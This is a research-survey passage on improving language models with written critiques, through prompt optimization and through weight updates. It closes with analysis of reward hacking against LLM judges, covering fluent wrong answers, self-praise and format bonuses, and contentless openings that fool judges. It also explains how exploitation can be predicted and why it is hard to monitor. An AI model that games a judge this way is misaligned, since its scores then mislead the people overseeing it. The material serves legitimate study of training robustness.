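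GEPA did less well on mathematics. On AIME 2025, GRPO raised accuracy from 27.3% to 38.0%, while GEPA reached 32.0%. On LiveBench-Math, GEPA beat GRPO by less than a percentage point.

GRPO may also be a weak baseline on the other tasks. After 24,000 rollouts it had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. The researchers tried several training settings, but in these runs they updated only a small set of added weights. That restriction probably doesn't explain the gap, because they found a similar one when they trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer. The results are good evidence that GEPA needs fewer rollouts, but weaker evidence that it reaches a higher final accuracy than well-tuned reinforcement learning.

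For molecules, the comparison is with REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method designed for chemistry. The score rewards strong binding to a protein in a docking simulation and subtracts a penalty for poor drug-likeness:

score = binding − 10 × (1 − drug-likeness)

In an example from Stanford AI Lab, one molecule has a binding strength of 6.8 and a drug-likeness of 0.824, for a score of about 5.0. Another binds slightly better, at 7.1, but its drug-likeness of 0.714 lowers its score to about 4.2. The written feedback lists both properties, so an editor can try to combine the better binding with the better drug-likeness.

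Averaged over six proteins, Feedback Descent scored 9.91 and REINVENT 8.90. Feedback Descent also needed 3.8 times fewer docking calls on average. On three proteins it beat the best of about 260,000 molecules in a reference database. However, besides the critiques, the editor received information about the target protein and comparisons with known compounds, and it could draw on whatever chemistry the language model had already learned.

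### Testing the critiques apart from the search

Lee and colleagues removed parts of the feedback while keeping the same editor. The table shows average scores over the six proteins.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Independent samples, no feedback | 8.13 |
| Preferences only | 8.17 |
| Critiques shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |
| TextGrad | 7.89 |
| Full Feedback Descent | 9.91 |

Preferences alone barely improved on independent sampling, but adding written feedback to them gained 1.74 points. This difference is the clearest evidence that the content of the feedback matters. The gain ranged from 0.4 points on one protein to 4.8 on another, and chance also had a large effect. In a further test, shuffling half the critiques did less harm than shuffling a quarter of them on two of the three proteins. The experiment didn't test an editor that sees the numerical score without the text, which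 would be the fairest comparison of critiques with scalar rewards.

TextGrad always edited the latest molecule without the accumulated history, and after 1,000 steps it did worse than independent sampling. Lee and colleagues conclude that the history is essential. But Feedback Descent also returns to its best molecules after a bad edit, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of remembering critiques from the effect of keeping good molecules.

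GEPA's results depend heavily on its search method. On the four tasks in the earlier table, it gained 12.4 points over the original prompt, but only 6.1 when it always edited the best prompt and 5.1 when it edited the best four. All three versions used written feedback, so this experiment does not measure what the feedback contributed. Across six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad, which uses critiques without a good search, gained 6.1 points. That was little more than the 5.6 points gained by MIPROv2, which has a good search but doesn't use critiques.

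Using a stronger model to edit the prompts can explain some of TextGrad's success with GPT-3.5, but it can't explain GEPA's success with Qwen3 8B, because that model improved its own prompts. The prompts Qwen3 8B wrote for itself also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average accuracy by 9 points.

### General advice and specific lessons

An editing model can improve a prompt without learning anything from the critiques of particular answers. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the editing model false answer keys for three sets of difficult questions. If critiques worked like gradients, the false keys should have made the prompts worse. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any set, although the tests could reliably detect only large effects. Rewriting the prompt in one step usually worked about as well as passing critiques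 back through a chain.

The researchers suggest that most of the benefit came from general instructions, such as reasoning step by step or avoiding the answer "unknown". Still, on logic puzzles and arithmetic, using the model's answers led to better prompts than simply asking a model to improve the prompt. These results need not conflict with the molecule experiments, where shuffled critiques did harm. Advice to reason carefully is useful even if the answer key is wrong, but advice about one molecule's structure may not fit another.

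Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, varied what the prompt editor read in a search similar to GEPA's. Qwen3.5-9B both answered the questions and edited the prompts. In most versions, it wrote five new prompts per round, and the search kept the one that did best on three examples if it beat the old prompt. The table shows gains in percentage points, averaged across all five datasets and across the four other than LiveBench-Math.

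| Answers shown to the editor | All five | Without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Balanced failures and successes | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Random sample | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| None, best of five edits taken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| None, first edit taken | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Showing the editor its failures raised accuracy on LiveBench-Math from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other datasets, blind edits followed by testing did at least as well on average. Zhou and Cheng ran each combination only once, so small differences mean little, but testing the edits accounts for part of the gain that seems to come from reflection.

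Some gains come from formatting. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. The study attributes the improvement to instructions that told the model to give only the final answer and to follow the answer key's conventions, such as exact values instead of decimals. The improvement is useful to anyone who needs answers in that format, but it does not show that the model got better at mathematics.

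### The sources of feedback and scores

Much of the feedback in these experiments came from programs with access to an answer key. For HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback function listed the relevant documents that the system had not found. For IFBench, it listed which instructions the answer had followed or broken. No critic had to work out what was wrong, and GRPO did not receive these details. GEPA's two largest leads over GRPO were on HotpotQA and HoVer. The results therefore show the value of accurate, detailed feedback, but not whether a language model's own critiques would work as well.

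The final prompt scores came from examples the editor had not seen, but usually used the same kind of scoring as the search. LeetCode Hard is a stricter check because TextGrad's feedback came from a few local tests, while the final score came from the website's hidden tests. For molecules, the docking program supplied both the feedback and the final result, so a high score shows success in the simulation, not in a laboratory.

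The drawings have the least independent check. GPT-5 Mini compared pictures of unicorns, robots and other subjects, and its critiques guided the edits. After five rounds, Feedback Descent's drawings won nearly every comparison with drawings a model had produced directly. When the search started from drawings made with the judge's criteria in the prompt, it won between 50% and 100% of comparisons. The paper describes no separate judge for these comparisons, and GPT-5 Mini also made some of the drawings. The win rates therefore don't show whether the drawings are better or merely suit this judge.

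### A defective starting prompt

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, found a case in which GEPA made a prompt worse. The official GEPA starting prompt for GSM8K had the model write its final answer before its working, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. Accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50% after optimization, compared with about 85% for a well-formed prompt.

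The editor kept responding to wrong answers with advice to reason step by step or check the arithmetic. It never identified the order of the fields as the problem, even when the researchers replaced Qwen3 8B with GPT-4o Mini as the editor. Such advice might help with arithmetic mistakes, but it was useless for a model that had already committed to an answer. GEPA's selection should have kept the original prompt if every edit was worse, so the validation scores were apparently misleading too.

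Liu and colleagues fixed the search with a system called VISTA, which reached 87.57% from the same starting prompt. One model suggests several possible causes of the failures, drawing partly on a list of common faults that the researchers wrote. Another writes a separate edit for each cause, and VISTA keeps the edit that improves accuracy most. VISTA also sometimes restarts from a blank prompt, which removes any fault in the original. Human knowledge and restarting therefore contributed to the recovery, along with better critiques.

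### Simpler search and weight training

Several studies from 2026 question whether elaborate searches justify the resources they use in code evolution, where a language model repeatedly modifies and combines programs and an evaluator selects the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares specialized systems with two simple methods: sampling programs independently and showing the model some earlier programs that ran successfully. In all four areas tested, at least one simple method matched or beat the specialized system on the same budget. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent sampling can often match evolution with a fraction of the tokens.

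Other results are more favorable to evolution. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the first study's simple methods did worse than leading evolutionary systems on the three problems it examined, although the paper's own fairly simple search outperformed both. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) optimizes programs for managing mobile networks. When each method could propose 64 programs, evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after its first attempts. The unit used to measure each method's budget may explain part of the disagreement, because a request that includes earlier programs uses more tokens than one that starts afresh.

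A short search can also be enough to improve a prompt. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) compares failures with similar questions that the model answered correctly, and a single edit raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 51.4% to 60.4%.

Editing the prompt sometimes doesn't help. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes training the weights of Qwen3 8B so that it endorses users' actions about as often as people do. As an alternative, the researchers ran GEPA with GPT-5 Mini as the editor, but in about 8,000 evaluations it found no instruction that improved on the original prompt. It may be hard to write a rule that matches human judgments case by case. Similarly, GRPO's lead on AIME suggests that some improvements in mathematical reasoning are easier to train into the weights than to explain in a prompt.

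## Updating a model's weights with critiques

A user who asks a trained model for `count_to` wants a correct program without having to review a faulty one first. Training on critiques therefore has to improve the first attempt, which the policy writes without seeing a critique.

The obvious approach is to have the policy answer, read a critique and answer again, and to reward both attempts with GRPO. Song and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B as the policy and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the critic. On Knights and Knaves, puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, 35.2% of first attempts were correct after this training, compared with 37.3% after ordinary GRPO. The policy had learned to revise, but little of that skill carried over to its first attempts. Puzzles about binary matrices were an exception, with first-attempt accuracy of 95.0%, compared with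 12.5% after ordinary GRPO.

### Imitating a selected revision

Scheurer and colleagues' 2023 method, imitation learning from language feedback, trains the policy to imitate selected revisions. The training examples leave out the critique, so the policy learns to produce each revision from the original prompt alone.

Its derivation starts from the same aim as reinforcement learning. An ideal policy would write each output x with a probability proportional to exp(β R(x)), where R is quality and β sets how strongly the policy favors the best outputs. The researchers can't sample from that policy, so they sample revisions instead. To correct for the difference, they would have to weight each revision by its ideal probability divided by its actual probability. They can't calculate the actual probability, so they assume it is the same for every revision. They also let β grow without limit, which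 puts all the weight on the best revision. This reduces the method to supervised learning on one revision per prompt.

Annotators described the most important shortcoming of each summary in a set covering 5,000 Reddit posts. Only very large models of that period could use such comments. In a test that asked models to remove particular offensive words, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a version with 6.7 billion.

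The model also had difficulty choosing among the revisions. Its choice beat a random revision in 56% of human comparisons, while the longest revision won 65%. Longer summaries may have covered more of the post, or the human evaluators may have favored length itself. After one round of training, with a reward model picking the best of 64 summaries, people preferred the results to human-written summaries 50.8% of the time.

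### Learning from the revision's reward

Song and colleagues propose two methods, which they call reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF). The first is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it gives when it has a critique to work from. The policy answers a prompt x_0 and receives a critique. It then writes a revision y_1 from x_1, which contains the prompt, the first attempt and the critique. The optimizer changes the probability of y_1 given x_0, as if the policy had written the revision as its first answer.

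The revision came from a policy that had read the critique, so an exact estimate of the gradient for first attempts needs a correction. It multiplies each revision's contribution by

π(y_1 | x_0) / π(y_1 | x_1)

This ratio is a product over all the tokens, so if each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00004. Most revisions then have almost no effect on the update, and a few with large ratios dominate it. The researchers drop the ratio, which introduces some bias but makes training more stable. Versions that kept the ratio but capped extreme values trained less steadily.

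Each revision's reward also needs a baseline to compare it with. GRPO would use the average reward of the group's revisions, but then a group in which every revision succeeds gives no update. This happens in about 43% of groups of eight when each revision succeeds with probability 0.9, and in 92% when the probability is 0.99, so the policy learns less from revisions as critiques make them more reliable.

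Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the group's N first attempts instead:

A_i = R(y_1,i) − (R(y_0,1) + … + R(y_0,N)) / N

Suppose two of eight first attempts at `count_to` are correct and all eight revisions are. With a GRPO-style baseline, the mean reward of the revisions themselves, each revision has an advantage of zero. Using the first attempts' mean reward of 0.25 as the baseline instead gives each revision an advantage of 0.75, so the policy learns to write the correct program on its first attempt. This advantage falls to zero once all the first attempts succeed too. In the experiments, the first-attempt baseline clearly beat the GRPO-style one. It also beat imitating only the correct revisions, which makes no use of the failed ones.

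### Predicting the critique

The second method trains the policy to write the critique that its own attempt received. The optimizer adds a prediction loss to ordinary training on both attempts:

loss = −log π(critique | prompt, attempt)

Song and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation of why this should improve first answers early in training. If only a fraction ε of attempts succeed, estimating even one component of the reward's gradient takes about 1/ε attempts, and the successes change the model's internal representations in only a few directions. Failed attempts also receive critiques, which can supply some of the missing directions. The analysis assumes a fixed set of outputs and a simplified model. The trained model can also improve its own answers by criticizing and revising them, though the gains level off after a few rounds.

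The table shows the quality of first attempts after training. The last two rows are scores out of 10 from language-model judges.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | RLTF, revisions | RLTF, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
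| LitBench, stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, varied writing | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were large on puzzles and modest on mathematics. When the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, the first method did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the policy, and some of its critiques may have contained solutions the policy could not have found on its own.

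### Re-scoring the original attempt

Hübotter and colleagues call their method of re-scoring an attempt, without writing a revision, self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO. The model is the self-teacher when it has read the feedback f on its attempt y, and the student when it has not. The loss is

L = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the part of the attempt before position t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's next-token distribution is from the self-teacher's. The optimizer holds the self-teacher fixed and moves the student toward it.

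The gradient has the same form as GRPO's, but each candidate token v at each position t has its own advantage, instead of one shared by the whole output:

A_t(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t) ]

Suppose the policy has written `range(1, n` and chooses between closing the bracket and adding 1 to `n`. The feedback is "n is missing." The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
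|---|---|---|---|---|
| `)`, as written | 0.75 | 0.10 | −2.01 | −0.25 |
| `+` | 0.25 | 0.90 | +1.28 | – |

GRPO penalizes every token in a failed attempt equally, including correct ones such as `def` and `return`. SDPO gives those correct tokens advantages near zero because the feedback doesn't change their probability. It also raises the probability of `+`, a token the policy never wrote. SDPO needs only one extra pass through the text and can learn from a group in which every attempt failed.

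On LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. During training, the policy saw the results of half of each problem's tests, and the final score used the full set. Because training and scoring used the same problems, the result shows that solutions passed unseen tests but does not show whether the policy improved on new problems.

To find out what caused the gain, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per output, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the feedback helped even without detailed credit for each token. Besides program messages, the self-teacher usually sees a correct solution if another attempt in the group found one. After 60 steps, training with messages alone reached 39.9%, with solutions alone 42.6%, and with both 48.3%. Messages alone therefore did about as well as GRPO's final 41.2%, and the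 large lead over GRPO required both.

SDPO also depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. It helped larger Qwen3 models much more than small ones, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The self-teacher cannot reason before it scores each token. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) points to evidence that finding an error can require written reasoning, and explores giving the teacher a critique.

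The self-teacher can also drift. When it used the student's latest weights at every step, training eventually diverged, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. Accuracy was 48.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.6% with one that stayed close to its original weights. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) found a similar risk when GPT-5 mini or the student itself wrote the critiques. On chemistry questions, a frozen teacher worked best, and the fastest-changing teacher left the student less accurate than before training.

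### When a better teacher makes the student worse

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) identifies two ways self-distillation can fail and proposes a method, DistIL, to avoid them. The paper's first example has three possible outputs and a teacher that earns more reward on average than the student. The last two columns apply the paper's formulas with a step size of 0.1.

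| Output | Reward | Student | Teacher | After an SDPO step | After a DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.386 | 0.410 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.552 | 0.515 |
| **Average reward** | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The mediocre output is nine times as likely under the student as under the teacher, so SDPO sharply reduces its probability. Most of the lost probability goes to the bad output, which was already common, and the average reward falls.

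DistIL replaces SDPO's loss with the forward cross-entropy:

L = −Σ_t Σ_v π_T(v) log π(v)

Here π_T is the teacher's distribution at position t. In an idealized step of size η, the student moves in a straight line toward the teacher, so its average reward rises by about η times the gap between the teacher's average reward and its own. Both losses are lowest when student and teacher agree, so with a fixed teacher the setback in the example would be temporary. In practice, however, the teacher usually changes along with the student, and a worse student can produce a worse teacher.

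The second failure is that SDPO can leave a bad early decision uncorrected. Suppose the first line of a program commits it to an unsuitable algorithm, but the self-teacher's distribution differs from the model's only on later lines. SDPO corrects only those later lines, because it compares the two distributions one position at a time. DistIL adds a term that passes later differences back to the earlier tokens that led to them.

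In the paper's two-step example, this term raises the average reward from 1/3 to 2/5 by steering the student away from a branch where it disagrees with the teacher. This works because the reward lies on another branch. Disagreement with the teacher is only a proxy for low reward, so if the reward had been on the avoided branch, the same update would have lowered the average to 1/5.

On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. The lead over SDPO is small, and the SDPO paper reports 48.8% under different sampling settings. The lead was somewhat larger on science questions, where Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO after five hours of training. The researchers also trained models on mathematics problems too hard for GRPO to have any successes to learn from. With reference solutions as the feedback, DistIL raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy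 on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 55.3%. Training the model to copy those solutions lowered accuracy to 43.1%.

### Critiques as marks on a text

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts critiques into token-level rewards. GPT-4o criticizes an output and then lists its good and poor passages, and a smaller model learns to do the same. Tokens in good passages receive a reward of 1, tokens in poor passages −1 and all others 0. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

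On code benchmarks, the policy solved an average of 66.1% of problems, compared with 62.5% for PPO with one score per output. When GPT-4o marked passages without first explaining its reasons, the policy solved 59.2%, less than the untrained model's 61.1%. Having GPT-4o explain its reasons first therefore improved the results, even though the policy never read the explanations.

Converting a critique into marks on tokens loses the fix it proposed. It also handles omissions badly, because missing text has no tokens to mark. In the paper's example, the critique faults a summary for leaving out a writer's fear of rejection, but the passages marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which have little to do with that omission. The smaller model's marks were also unreliable outside code. In code, 84% of the tokens it marked as poor matched GPT-4o's marks, compared with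 46% in open-ended answers.

### Asking for an output that earns praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, put the feedback before the prompt and train the policy to reproduce the output that received it. In use, they put praise there instead, such as "Correct and clear". The resulting feedback-conditional policy should follow

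π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o)

Here π_ref is the original policy and p(c | x, o) is the probability that output o receives feedback c. The method needs no score, but the evaluator's mistakes affect what the model learns. Suppose one in four of the original policy's programs is correct, and the evaluator praises 90% of correct programs and 10% of faulty ones. Asking the trained model for a praised program then gives a correct one 75% of the time. If long comments led the evaluator to praise half of the faulty programs, the figure would fall to 38%.

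GPT-5-nano wrote the feedback. The researchers first trained the policy on a fixed set of outputs, then repeatedly prompted it for outputs that would earn praise and collected new feedback on them. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 38.7%. GRPO, using numerical scores from the same evaluator, reached 38.4%, and both peaked within about 30 steps, so the written feedback didn't noticeably speed up learning. The researchers still checked answers to pick one right and one wrong output per prompt for the first stage, and still used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which feedback counted as praise.

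### Critiques only where every attempt failed

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses critiques only when all eight attempts at a problem fail. GPT-4o summarizes what went wrong, and the policy tries again with the summary inserted in a fixed slot in its reasoning. A program then checks the new answers. If some are right and some wrong, GRPO updates the policy by comparing them. If all are right, the optimizer makes them more probable relative to the failed answers from the previous round. If all are wrong, the policy gets one more critique, and if every answer is still wrong, the problem produces no update. A misleading critique can therefore waste attempts but can't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

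With Qwen3-4B, MulFeRL averaged 68.4% on eight benchmarks, compared with 61.2% for GRPO. The policy sees the critique while it learns from the new answers, yet its answers also improved when the critique slot was empty. Song and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on both attempts often did little to improve the first. Part of MulFeRL's gain may come from the additional attempts. The main ablations remove the repeated attempts, the comparison with the previous round, or the critique slot, but none repeats the attempts without a critique.

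### The methods compared

The results below come from different tasks and models, so they can't rank the methods.

| Method | Source of feedback | Signal that changes the weights | Baseline | Result, with baseline in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning from language feedback | People | One selected revision | Human-written summaries | Preferred 50.8% of the time, with best-of-64 selection |
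| RLTF, revisions | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Revision's reward minus average first reward | GRPO | Knights and Knaves: 80.2% (37.3%) |
| RLTF, prediction | Same | Rewards and the text of the critique | GRPO | Knights and Knaves: 88.0% (37.3%) |
| SDPO | Program messages and the policy's own solutions | Change in each token's probability after feedback | GRPO | LiveCodeBench: 48.8% (41.2%) |
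| DistIL | Program messages | Teacher's token probabilities and later disagreement | SDPO | LiveCodeBench: 48.2% (46.7%) |
| Text2Grad | Model trained on GPT-4o's critiques | 1, 0 or −1 for each token | PPO | Code: 66.1% (62.5%) |
| Feedback-conditional policy | GPT-5-nano | Outputs paired with their feedback | GRPO | Mathematics: 38.7% (38.4%) |
| MulFeRL | GPT-4o | Checked answers after a critique | GRPO | Eight benchmarks: 68.4% (61.2%) |

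### Program messages and model-written critiques

The LiveCodeBench results for SDPO and DistIL show that updating a model's weights using reliable feedback can improve it, but they are little evidence about critics because the feedback came from running code. Messages from running code describe only symptoms, so some methods have a model interpret them first. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), a model reads the whole sequence of actions and writes a diagnosis for each step. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that raw messages were not enough for effective self-distillation when successes were rare. Explaining the cause of the failures and keeping the lessons for later attempts recovered much of the lost performance.

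Results with model-written critiques vary widely. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model on critiques from a frozen critic that followed its reasoning step by step. The model outperformed one trained with GRPO by 16.1 percentage points and one trained by self-distillation from a reference solution by 5.3. They attribute the 5.3-point gain to how closely the critiques matched the model's own attempt. A reference solution may take a different route and so lower the probability of correct steps, whereas the step-by-step critiques changed the probabilities only of tokens where the reasoning failed.

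Li and colleagues found much smaller gains when they gave several methods critiques from the same models. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over the eight benchmarks. GRPO without critiques raised this average to 61.2%. The RLTF column shows results for the version of RLTF that predicts critiques.

| Critic | SDPO | RLTF | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9% | 58.4% | 61.3% |
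| The untrained policy itself | 60.1% | 59.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 62.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.8% | 68.4% |

SDPO and RLTF did slightly worse than GRPO when the critiques came from the untrained version of the policy, and slightly better when they came from GPT-4o. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, both fell just short of GRPO even with GPT-4o's critiques. Li and colleagues designed MulFeRL, so they may have tuned the other methods less carefully. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the benefit in these experiments came from the critic's greater knowledge, and that a weak critic can do more harm than good unless a program checks the results.

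Detailed feedback can also teach a model shortcuts that depend on information it won't have in use. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, calls this leakage. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) describes students whose teacher had seen solutions in training. At test time, the students had only the question but still wrote phrases such as "the given solution". A policy trained on critiques could similarly learn to write as if a reviewer had already commented.

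### Evidence of exploitation during training

Most of these experiments could not have revealed exploitation of a critic or judge, because SDPO, DistIL and MulFeRL mainly used unit tests or answer keys to score outputs, both during and after training.

The way results are reported can also hide a decline late in training. Li and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, and Hübotter and colleagues report the highest accuracy within five hours for their science tasks. Agrawal and colleagues instead plot the whole course of training. In their plots, the share of biology questions that SDPO solved in at least one of 16 attempts fell markedly after about 100 steps. The answers were graded against an answer key, so the decline reflects unstable training rather than exploitation of a judge's errors.

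Song and colleagues' writing experiments did use judges, so they offer a limited check for exploitation. The policies trained on LitBench's stories, and GPT-4.1 mini then judged them on WritingBench. RLTF with revisions gained 4.6 points on LitBench but only 1.0 on WritingBench. Feedback Descent, which changed the text but not the weights, gained 4.05 points on LitBench and lost 0.41 on WritingBench. Exploitation of the first judge would produce this pattern, but so could poor transfer, since WritingBench also contains other kinds of writing.

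Text2Grad's code results come from unit tests independent of its learned reward model. They show that the policy improved by the end of training, but not whether longer training would have made it worse. Scheurer and colleagues used human evaluators but trained for only one round.

Luo and colleagues come closest to the necessary test because they track both GPT-5-nano's scores and accuracy against answer keys during training. GRPO's scores rose above those of the feedback-conditional policy while accuracy stayed about the same. They take this as evidence that the feedback-conditional policy avoids reward hacking. However, GRPO's accuracy didn't collapse, and the scores also covered qualities such as clarity, so some of the extra points may have been deserved.

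Their own method also had a problem with a surface feature. Some of the praise they asked for described answers as concise. The policy wrote shorter answers, GPT-5-nano praised them as concise, and training on that praise made the next answers shorter still. Within about 70 steps, answers had steadily shortened and training had become less stable. Removing every mention of length from the requested praise stopped the decline. The written feedback drove this loop, rather than a numerical reward, because it named the feature that the policy went on to exaggerate.

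## How training against an LLM judge rewards surface features

Training against an LLM judge reinforces a mistake only if the policy sometimes makes it and the judge accepts it. A few updates can then turn a rare mistake into the policy's usual answer.

### One accepted error in a group of eight

Suppose an LLM judge without an answer key grades eight attempts at a hard mathematics problem, giving 1 to those it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. It accepts one attempt that sets out its working fluently but gets the last sum wrong. It rejects the other seven, which are muddled and also wrong. The group's mean reward is 0.125, so under GRPO the fluent attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others has −0.125. These advantages would be the same if the fluent attempt were correct.

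A simplified policy with one adjustable weight for each kind of answer illustrates the effect of training against the judge. At first, the policy writes the fluent wrong answer 12.5% of the time, a correct answer 4% of the time and a muddled one otherwise. The judge accepts every fluent or correct answer. Each update multiplies the probability p of a kind of answer by exp(5pA), where A is its advantage and 5 is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The formula includes p because answers the policy samples more often contribute more to the update.

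| Updates | Fluent and wrong | Correct | Muddled and wrong | Judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 4.0% | 83.5% | 16.5% |
| 1 | 31.1% | 7.0% | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 7.9% | 17.4% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 92.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 96.6% |

Accuracy nearly doubles at first, because the judge also rewards correct answers. It then falls as the fluent error replaces them, while the acceptance rate keeps rising. The fluent error comes to dominate only because it was more common than correct answers at the start. If the two starting shares were swapped, training against the same judge would teach the policy to answer correctly.

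Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for this reversal. Let a be the share of outputs that the evaluator accepts and w the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Accuracy falls while reward rises if

a × (rate of change of w) > (1 − w) × (rate of change of a)

The left side is the accuracy lost as wrong answers replace correct ones among the accepted outputs, and the right side is the accuracy gained from higher acceptance. Accepted errors tend to keep growing because the more common they are, the more they contribute to each update. They also grow if the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones, such as tidier working, make accepted errors more likely still. The opposite can also happen, and training then reduces the errors' share.

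Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect such errors from the training record alone, even with access to every output, verdict and weight. In the example, the record would look the same if the fluent answers were right, so finding the errors requires a gold measure, such as an audit of some accepted answers.

### Wording, self-praise and format

Surface features can spread in the same way. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied them one at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving a judge known biases. They added 0.5 to the score of any output with a chosen feature: particular words, blessings, self-praise or a rigid format. They trained Qwen3-4B separately for each feature on two datasets and used the score without the bonus as the reference.

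The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began after 116 steps for the preferred words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. The more often a feature appeared in good outputs early in training, the sooner the policy exploited it. Good outputs had slightly higher odds of containing the preferred words than bad ones did, but only about half the odds of containing self-praise. Rewarding good outputs may therefore have made the preferred words more common even before the bonus had much effect.

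The policy did not exploit the bonus in the other two settings, blessings in instruction-following tasks and the rigid format in health answers. The researchers suspect that it produced these features too rarely for training to reinforce them. Where the policy did exploit the bonus, its performance could fall sharply. Training on health questions without a bonus raised its score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

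### Predicting the first loophole

Lyu and colleagues measured both conditions before training to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They studied answers with no mathematical content, which some judges accept even when given a reference answer for comparison. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had found that many LLM judges rewarded contentless openings, and that training judges on such cases made them much more robust.

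The judge's false-positive rate for a pattern is the share of problems on which it accepts that pattern as a correct answer. The policy's propensity is how often it writes the pattern. Lyu and colleagues combine them into a measure called exposure:

exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

N is the number of outputs per training step, which was 256 in these experiments, so exposure is the number of rewards the pattern is expected to earn per step at the start of training. Measuring exposure took 471 problems for each judge and 4,000 outputs (about 5% of those in one training run) from each starting policy on problems of a given difficulty.

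The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled outputs matched any of the 14 patterns in the study. The researchers therefore used a short fine-tuning stage to plant the patterns in varying amounts. In each of six runs, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure would conflict with either the propensity or the false-positive rate. The table shows two of these runs, which used the same judge.

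| Run | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In the first run, the policy exploited pattern A first, even though the judge accepted B more readily. In the second, it exploited B first, even though it wrote C more often. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps.

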